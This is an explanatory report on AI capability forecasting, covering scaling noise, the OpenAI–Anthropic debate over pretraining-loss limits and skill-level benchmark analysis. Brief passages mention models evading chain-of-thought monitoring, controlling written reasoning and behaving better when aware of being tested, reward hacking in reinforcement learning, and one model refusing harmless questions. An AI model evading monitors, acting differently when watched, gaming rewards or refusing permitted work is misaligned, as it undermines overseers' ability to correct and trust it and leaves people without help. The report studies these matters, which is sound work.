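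Poorly chosen training settings are one source of noise. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, on models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. With four combinations per model size, they could not see a scaling law even for the loss, but with 256 they obtained an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

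Forecasts of test scores are often based on forecasts of the loss, so these errors carry over to them. Better tuning would not fix everything, since the same researchers note that even well-chosen scoring methods reduce the irregularity in test results without eliminating it.

### When identical training gives different results

Most scaling curves show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained many copies of each model. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its training examples.

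In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 copies at each size. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

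Suppose successful copies of a model score 90%, failed copies score zero, and the share of successes rises from 45% to 55% from one model size to the next. The mean score rises from about 41% to 50%, while the median score rises from 0% to 90%. A researcher who trained one copy at each size could see a sudden jump, steady failure, or even a decline.

The groups were not a product of all-or-nothing scoring, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues used the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes continuously. There was also a real minimum size, since no copy with one or two layers learned the method but some with three did. The most common result jumped only at a larger size. Training only one model at each size would therefore have suggested that the task required a larger network than it did.

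Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the researchers partly reset an existing one, Qwen2.5, and retrained it from 80 random starting points on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the half-billion-parameter version scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies still scored close to zero, while others matched or beat the 25% expected from random guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored in that range when MMLU made up 10% of the mixture.

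The loss on MMLU answers also split the smaller copies into groups, and a statistical test showed that the split was very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the training losses of the 80 copies formed one smooth cluster, so copies with similar training losses could differ in whether they could take the test at all. This qualifies the finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities. The case is narrow, though, because the ability was mainly answering in the right format, and all the copies inherited most of their parameters from the same model.

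Scores were even more widely split in a grammar experiment. Researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models scored around 70% on new sentences that distinguished the two rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

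If an ability appears in 20% of training runs, a developer who trains five models has about a one-in-three chance of not seeing it in any of them. Its absence from a few models is therefore weak evidence that models of that size cannot have it.

### A claimed change that the loss does not show

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, reports that the relationship between abilities changes as models grow, while the loss follows a single power law. In the Pythia family, scores on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, rise as scores on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, fall (correlation −0.989). In larger models from several families, the two scores rise together. Amin estimates that the switch comes at about 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia and argues that it cannot be detected from loss curves.

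The correlation of −0.989 comes from eight models and two tests. Any two scores that change steadily with model size will have a correlation near 1 or −1, so this value adds little to the observation that one score rose and the other fell. Such a strong correlation across all eight models does make a reversal within the family unlikely. The uncertainty range for the switch is 2.9 billion to 13.4 billion parameters, so its upper end is above the size of the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion.

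Amin's full data set has 63 models from 16 families. The estimated switch ranges from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, and some families show no switch at all. A threshold that can differ for every family is hard to refute. Amin also presents the OLMo family as independent confirmation, but that comparison uses only two model sizes, and Amin had used OLMo's scores to set the expected switching point.

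In another analysis, Amin divides the scores by model width, and the negative correlations become positive in all five families tested. Amin acknowledges that dividing two scores by the same growing number can produce a positive correlation on its own. Abilities can change in different ways even when the loss curve is smooth, but the repeated training runs by Zhao and colleagues are much better evidence of this than Amin's correlations.

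### Forecasting from more than the average loss

Recent forecasting methods use information that the average loss leaves out. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tests, the predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. The method also worked on tests and model families absent from its training data.

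That average error, like other averages, can hide a rare but large miss. If the method missed a 60-point jump on one of the 66 tests and predicted all the others perfectly, its mean error would be only 0.9 points. To judge whether the method could warn of a rare ability, a developer would need to know its largest errors and whether they involved sudden gains.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most forecasting methods also require either a family of models of different sizes or scores that are already above chance. If no existing model has shown an ability, there are no above-chance scores to extrapolate from.

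*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this problem by giving models hints. A small model that never solves a problem alone may solve it with a strong hint, while a larger one may need only a weak hint. The method fits a formula to accuracy across model sizes and hint strengths, then uses it to predict how well a larger model will do without hints. Its forecasts were reliable even when the smaller models scored close to zero on the original test. One intended use is to help safety teams anticipate dangerous abilities. But giving a useful hint requires knowing something about the solution, which is much easier for an existing test question than for an unproved theorem or a new kind of attack.

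## What does pretraining loss reveal and miss about finished models?

Much of the evidence on scaling comes from models that have only been pretrained, while the models people use have also been post-trained. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several years of loss figures while debating whether to use loss as a limit on AI development. Readers can use those figures to check how closely a model's loss matched the ability of the finished product.

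### OpenAI's case for loss

Pachocki treats a language model as a compressor. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text, because likely tokens can have short codes. In his view, most other training methods only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to compress, so progress in compression is the thing to track.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 models on the same text from its own codebase, which the models had not trained on. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in writing before it answered, which made later reasoning models possible. Large gains in cybersecurity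 and mathematics came below 0.8, and groundbreaking mathematics came at about 0.76.

The differences in loss look less dramatic as probabilities. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the chart uses natural logarithms, so the geometric mean probability assigned to the correct tokens rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at a loss of 0.76.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that he does not know which "transformative capabilities" to expect at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, and that "we may not be testing for them today". Models may be close to that range. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's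 loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, getting from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months.

He therefore proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current monitoring to work less well on stronger models.

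Pretraining loss has practical advantages as a yardstick. OpenAI has used it for years, whereas models quickly reach the top of most benchmarks. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts.

But nobody knows how low the loss can go, as Pachocki concedes, and near that floor a small improvement could mean a large gain in ability. With the Pythia exponent of 0.083, used purely as an illustration, the quantization model implies that the drop in loss from 0.761 to 0.732 would mean about four times as many skills if the floor were 0.5, and more than 2,000 times as many if it were 0.7.

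### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's losses. He compared both companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The table shows some of the figures that 机器之心 reports. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only within each company.

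| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
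| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Across the three Claude Sonnet models, scores rose by 10.5 points while loss hardly changed.

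Kaplan's examples are mostly from 2024 and 2025, when reasoning models were new, but his figures include a smaller mismatch between loss and score from 2026. Anthropic's internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly lower. Its loss was within 0.001 of Fable 5.2's, yet it scored 3.6 points lower.

On Epoch AI's public index, the best available score rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, and by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. If a point means about the same on Epoch's index and Anthropic's version of it, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals more than a year of progress at the faster rate. Scores on the two versions were almost the same for o1 and differed by about two points for o3. However, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, the versions are not directly comparable because Anthropic's relies mostly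 on benchmarks that only Anthropic uses.

Anthropic ran Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in the public one. This makes it hard to rank Claude against GPT, but it doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

### How post-training adds ability without lowering loss

The quantization model ranks skills by how often they help to predict the training text. Post-training replaces those frequencies with ones the developer chooses. A skill relevant to one token in a million of ordinary text might be necessary for one reinforcement-learning task in twenty. A model that attempts a million tasks from that mix would practise the skill about 50,000 times, with a reward whenever the whole task succeeds. This practice does not change the pretraining loss, which is measured before post-training begins.

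Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. A model might have learned an uncommon technique from a few thousand documents but rarely use it. Post-training can teach the model when to use the technique and how to use it more consistently. Consistency matters most on long tasks, where one failed step can spoil the whole attempt.

Pretraining loss also misses the ability a model gains from written reasoning, because the model cannot write notes before it predicts each token when a developer measures loss. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a hard problem a probability of 5% when it has to answer at once, but 80% after a page of working. If the test text contains only the problem and the answer, the loss on that answer is 3 nats, no matter how much the working would help. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says chain-of-thought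 reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The newsletter concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model.

### How much progress comes from elsewhere?

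Over longer periods, loss still falls as index scores rise. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.143 and the score rose by 49 points. But almost everything about language models improved over those years, so the trend cannot show how much of the gain came from better pretraining.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one. He then tried to separate the effects of loss and release date by fitting a formula that uses both to predict a finished model's score on the public index.

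Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best scores among all the models studied rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) would have happened with no improvement in loss. If the same held for the leading closed models, a limit on how low loss can go could at most halve the speed of progress.

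The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores, but the release date stands in for everything other than loss that changed over time, including better post-training, longer reasoning, and perhaps training aimed at the benchmarks. The estimate also comes from a period without a limit. Under a limit, developers would have more reason to invest in post-training, and scores at a fixed loss might rise faster. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

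### A lower bound on ability

Kaplan still considers loss more informative than the amount of computing power used in training. According to Anthropic figures reported by 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI use that number as their threshold. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many such laws assume capability comes from larger-scale pretraining.

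Kaplan describes loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A very low loss is good evidence that a model will be strong after normal post-training, but as o3 shows, a higher loss is much weaker evidence that it won't be. Loss is therefore more useful for warning that a model may be too capable than for showing that it isn't, but a limit has to provide reassurance that the models it permits are not too capable.

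Even the lower bound applies only to general ability. The test text is OpenAI's own source code, so skill in virology would probably help predict almost none of its tokens. A falling loss on that text could be evidence of better virology skills only because models that predict code well tend to be stronger in general.

### What developers might do under a limit

A measure that works well for research can become unreliable once developers have a reason to manipulate it. Kaplan argues that loss is especially vulnerable because customers don't pay for it. A developer could make the loss look worse at little commercial cost by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Developers also make some of these changes for ordinary technical reasons, so intent would be hard to prove.

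A developer could easily make a model's loss look worse than its abilities warrant. If the developer altered the model to always give 10% of its probability to meaningless tokens, spread thinly over thousands of them, the probability of every real token would fall by a tenth and the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. That would raise GPT-6.2 Astra's loss from 0.761 to 0.866, close to GPT-4.5's. Yet the model's first choice of token would almost always stay the same, and the developer could undo the change by ignoring the meaningless tokens. An auditor with access to the model would notice such a crude change.

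Davidmanheim thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer sabotages it on a particular dataset. Kaplan, by contrast, argues that a developer could lower its score on a capabilities index only by selling a worse product or lying. That may be too optimistic, since index scores also depend on how the developer configures the model when running it.

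Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss alone would encourage developers to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence that stronger pretraining may be safer, he reports automated tests of misaligned behaviour on four models that went through post-training at about the same time. Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretrained model, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67, where lower scores are better.

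Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its better behavior. The comparison tests his concern indirectly, because it varies the strength of the pretrained model rather than the amount of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI worries that as pretraining loss falls, its models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he expects better pretraining to improve the monitoring models too, and thinks restricting only pretraining would be riskier overall.

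### Whose loss, and on what text?

A shared limit would also need a shared unit, because loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one model's tokenizer cuts it into 30% more tokens. That model's total loss is spread over more tokens, so a loss of 0.91 per token, GPT-4's level, would become 0.70. This is in the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, even though the model predicts the passage no better than the other one.

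Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes removes the tokenizer's effect. Ivanov adjusted for tokenizers in his comparison, and when Davidmanheim raised an objection, OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

The tokenizer may also affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart does not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the test code into 5% fewer tokens, it would raise the loss per token by about 5%, and the small drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o could hide a larger improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little held-out text, so the difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3 may not reflect a real difference between the models.

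The choice of text could matter too. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov found little sign of this in open models, where the estimated share of progress at a fixed loss hardly changed whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other material. Losses on individual datasets did not always agree as closely.

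Researchers can often predict loss on one dataset from loss on another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* that simple shifted power laws relate the two losses, and used these laws to predict results for larger training runs. But fitting the laws requires models tested on both datasets, which outsiders don't have for OpenAI's and Anthropic's private test sets.

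### Equal loss before post-training

Two pretrained models with the same loss may differ in what they can learn next. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on simplified datasets until they reached the lowest possible loss. Larger models did better on later tasks, as did models that kept training after the loss had stopped falling and models trained with certain algorithms.

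Among these models, the best predictor was flatness, or how little the loss changes after a small change to the network's parameters. The proposed explanation is that training keeps moving a network towards flatter regions after the loss has levelled off, and that networks in those regions adapt better to new tasks.

This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss score about equally on tests, whatever their size. But they trained all their models on the same text, with the same tokenizer and similar methods, and tested them without reinforcement learning. Loss was a good guide to test scores when most other things were equal, which isn't true of GPT-4o and o1, or of models from two different companies.

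### Two accelerations at different times

Pretraining loss and benchmark scores have sped up at different times, which suggests that loss is not closely linked to the ability of finished models. In OpenAI's data, Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then about seven times as fast. The best score on Epoch AI's public index began to rise more than twice as fast in September 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. 机器之心 reports that METR, the research organisation that published their analysis, also noted that the index did not speed up nearly as much as the loss in 2026.

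*gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests an ordinary reason for the sudden fall in loss. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then several improvements may have arrived together in a model from around March 2026. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that each company's index scores began rising faster at one point, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps when each began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Both explanations are consistent with pretraining and post-training advancing on separate schedules.

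METR researchers have since offered another hypothesis, that models differ in how much they benefit from producing many tokens. The Swedish site Techkoll describes their note in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Under this hypothesis, an index score would depend on both how well a model predicts each token and how much it gains from a long answer, while loss reflects only the first. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

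### Kaplan's alternative measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model. These include a capabilities index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside each company would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

Anthropic had already published figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Kaplan also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, to allow time for testing.

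A capabilities index would have shown the jump from GPT-4o to o1 that pretraining loss did not show, but the index is still an average over many tasks. Of Kaplan's proposed measures, the monitoring tests come closest to checking a specific dangerous ability directly.

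## What do benchmark averages hide, and can skills be scored one by one?

A capabilities index can summarise dozens of tests in one number because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. This correlation is the best reason to trust averages, but it applies only to abilities that somebody has tested. Several research groups have tried to score many skills separately instead. Their methods show strengths and weaknesses that an average hides, but they need far more data and still miss some kinds of rare ability.

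### Why one number works so well

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Rankings correlated almost as strongly between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied 77 open models from 21 families. They applied principal component analysis to the models' test scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation among models, then a second sum that explains the most of what remains, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation. A second component for reasoning and a third for programming brought the total to about 97%.

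These components also helped with forecasting. Within each model family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, which takes much more complicated abilities than the simple tests measure. The forecast still required an agent test and the weaker models' scores on it.

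The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar idea but can compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, give every model one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, that determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

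A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted all the capability and difficulty values together, using about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, a 2023 model and a 2025 model can share a scale even if they have no test in common.

An isolated gain has little effect on such an index. Suppose, as a simplification, that the index is the plain average of 40 estimates of a model's capability, one from each benchmark. If one of those estimates rises by 40 points, the index rises by one point. The index's designers acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies. Epoch AI's guide to the index also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

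### A deep ability or many separate ones?

The correlations between test scores result partly from which models researchers compare. Models from 2019 do worse than models from 2025 on almost any test, so even unrelated abilities look correlated over a long enough period. Rankings on different tests may agree less among models released within a few months of one another.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker general component in more recent benchmarks, where it accounted for about half of the variation. A second component had borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models.

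Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since it seems to reflect what Anthropic chose to work on.

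In the deep world, a rare, untested ability should improve along with the average. In the contingent world, it could lag far behind until a developer trains for it, then improve quickly while most other scores barely change.

### What a figure of 97% leaves out

A few components can explain nearly all the variation in test scores and still miss an important ability. Take the earlier example of a 10,000-question benchmark with 20 questions on one skill. Suppose half of all models get 50% of those questions right and the other half get none. The skill then adds 0.1 percentage point to the scores of the first group, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.05 points across models. If overall scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the skill is unrelated to other abilities, it accounts for

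(0.05 / 10)² = 0.000025

or 25 parts in a million of the variation.

The analysis can miss an ability even when a whole benchmark is devoted to it. If 40 benchmarks have equal weight, each contributes 2.5% of the total variation. Three components could therefore explain 97% of the total variation but none of the variation in one of the benchmarks.

If no existing model has an ability, or every model has it equally, the ability causes no variation between models. A component analysis of existing models therefore cannot contain a separate component for an ability that only the next model will have.

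### Equal averages, different profiles

Sorting questions by topic shows how much two models with similar averages can differ. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduced BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions in ten languages. A small language model labels each question by its subject, the type of skill it requires and whether it concerns a particular culture. On the researchers' validation sets, the model was 87% accurate for subject and 97% accurate for skill.

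The researchers tested 15 open models on about 33,000 English questions, then compared pairs whose overall scores were within five percentage points. The median gap in overall score was 1.24 points, but the median gap within a category was much larger, at 4.70 points across subjects, 5.02 across types of skill and 4.49 across levels of cultural specificity. When the researchers compared science with art and sports, the two models' ranking reversed in 29.5% of all pairs.

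Chance explains little of the gap across types of skill, because BenchHub has only three types (knowledge, reasoning, and values or alignment), with an average of about 11,000 questions each. But these types are so broad that a five-point difference between models on "reasoning" doesn't show which kinds of reasoning are responsible.

The labels also showed that benchmark names often describe their contents poorly. About 65% of the English questions fell outside their benchmarks' advertised subjects. More than half of MMLU's questions are about the humanities and social sciences, while 76% of those in its Korean counterpart are about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model could therefore score differently on the two because of their subjects rather than their languages.

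### Rare failures near the top of the scale

An average close to 100% can hide narrow weaknesses, just as a low average can hide narrow strengths. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people usually find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one original and three close variants, so users can check whether a model still succeeds when small details change.

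Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate the chance that four attempts at a question would all succeed. If a model gets five out of six right, its ordinary accuracy on the question is 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four answers contain no mistake, so its consistency score is 33%. Their strictest measure requires four correct attempts at each of the four questions in a family, or 16 correct answers.

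| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | 16 attempts across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on whole families. Refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for 4.4 of those points.

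A model inevitably scores lower when it has to succeed 16 times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 97.8%. If every attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, the model would complete only about 70% of families. It completed 92.4% because its failures were concentrated on a few questions, some of which it got wrong every time.

The models often failed on the same questions, too. In one family of four questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed at least once on the same question. The 18 models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but made only 11 mistakes on the other three combined. A tester who had written only those three would have concluded that the models could handle this kind of problem.

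Human accuracy was a poor guide to where models would be weak. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled with counting objects, which people found easy. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Still, a skill may be rare in models even if people find it routine, or already common even if people find it hard.

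### Diagnosing skills from right and wrong answers

Sorting questions into categories works best when each question requires one skill. Cognitive diagnosis, a method from educational testing, handles questions that require several. Its main input is a table, called a Q-matrix, that lists the skills each question requires. The method then uses a test-taker's answers to infer which skills the test-taker probably has.

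Jo and Wilson describe a simple version. A test-taker who has the required skills still gets a question wrong with some slip probability, s, and one who lacks them gets it right with some guess probability, g:

P(correct) = 1 − s with the required skills, or g without them

The evaluator also has to decide whether a question requires all of its listed skills or any one of them. Under an AND rule, a question such as 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Under an OR rule, any one of the listed skills is enough, as when a problem can be solved in several ways.

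Suppose a question needs one skill. Models that have the skill slip and answer wrongly 10% of the time, and models that lack it guess correctly 25% of the time. If the evaluator starts with a 50% probability that a model has the skill, one correct answer raises that probability to 78%, and a second correct answer on a similar question raises it to 93%.

In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 3,811 language models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. They asked GPT-4o-mini to list the skills needed for each question, which produced 13,276 different descriptions. A clustering program then merged similar descriptions into 100 skills. Three annotators checked a sample of the links between questions and skills and accepted 84% of them by majority vote.

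Instead of a strict AND or OR rule, SkillEval learns from the data how skills combine. It predicts the chance of a correct answer as

σ(f(α(θ − d) × q))

where θ lists the model's mastery of every skill and d lists how difficult the question is on each one. The list q contains a one for each skill the question needs and a zero for the rest, α measures how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. The function f is a small neural network designed so that more mastery never lowers the predicted chance of success.

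One example question, about people trading books, required tracking both the order of events and who owned what. Models with both skills got it right 74% of the time, compared with 22% to 33% for models with only one and 10% for models with neither.

The skill scores stayed stable when Arda and colleagues retrained the system from different random starting points. Each skill's scores had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. For a rival method with unnamed dimensions, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.43, even after the researchers rotated its dimensions to match as closely as possible.

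Stable scores are not necessarily informative, however. Arda and colleagues tested whether a model's mastery scores helped predict its accuracy on new questions. After they controlled for its accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 existing subtasks, the correlation was only 0.02. A developer could have predicted accuracy on new questions almost as well from the 38 subtask scores, without cognitive diagnosis.

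Skill scores also depend on which skills the evaluator lists. When Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models, their first list left poor social reasoning as the only explanation for low scores on a film recommendation task. They then used a related method whose list also included world knowledge. Social reasoning scores based on the same answers were much higher, because a lack of knowledge could explain the failures instead. If a list omits a consequential skill, evidence about that skill can likewise be counted towards another one.

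### Letting the scores define the skills

Factor analysis looks for groups of tests on which the same models do well or badly, so it does not need a list of skills. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied it to the scores of 60 models on 44 tests. They assume that a model's score on a test is the sum of its strengths in a few hidden factors, each weighted by how much the test depends on that factor, plus a remainder specific to the test.

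They found eight factors, then used language models to name each one based on the tests most closely linked to it. Some factors didn't match the usual test categories. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA belonged mainly to a factor for graduate-level reasoning, while TriviaQA was more closely linked to reading long documents. A mathematics test shared a factor with a summarisation test, perhaps because both reward precision.

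The factors barely changed when the researchers randomly left out 30% of the models. The factors also distinguished between two models that had almost identical ratings from human users, 1322 and 1316, but quite different strengths.

Maimon and colleagues chose factor analysis over principal component analysis because it separates variation that tests share from variation specific to one test, which they treat as noise. This keeps one odd test from distorting the factors, but a rare skill is likely to look like the same noise. The factors left 38% of MMLU's variation unexplained, the most of any test. Some of that could be measurement error, and some could be knowledge that no other test in the collection measures.

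One of the rules used to choose the number of factors also works against rare skills, because it requires a factor to account for more variation than a single test does. A skill that affects only one of the 44 tests cannot meet that requirement, however important it is.

Their method for profiling a new model has a similar drawback. It uses only 12 tests, chosen because the factors explain them especially well, and estimates the other scores from the results. An unexpected result on those 12 tests can indicate that the model doesn't fit the usual pattern. But tests chosen this way tend to be the ones whose scores are easiest to predict from the others, so they are unlikely to reveal a new specialised skill.

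### Reading concepts from inside a model

A third approach gets its list of concepts from a model's internal activity. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another program gives each feature a short description, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". The list for the paper's main model, Llama 3.1 8B, contains more than 45,000 concepts.

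The researchers first measured how strongly each concept is active in a benchmark's questions. If a concept is hardly ever active, the benchmark probably does not test anything related to it. They then calculated the model's score for each concept:

score = Σ (m_i × s_i) / Σ s_i

Here m_i is the model's result on question i, from 0 to 1, and s_i is the concept's average strength in that question. If a concept has a strength of 3 in a question the model gets wrong and 1 in a question it gets right, the concept's score is 25%.

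Across ten common benchmarks, 314 concepts were missing entirely, including several about legal compliance and about explaining what an AI system can and cannot do. In a separate analysis of SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software, computer security was among the most underrepresented concepts. None of the 12 projects that supply its questions focuses on security, so a high score on SWE-Bench is weak evidence about a model's ability to find security flaws.

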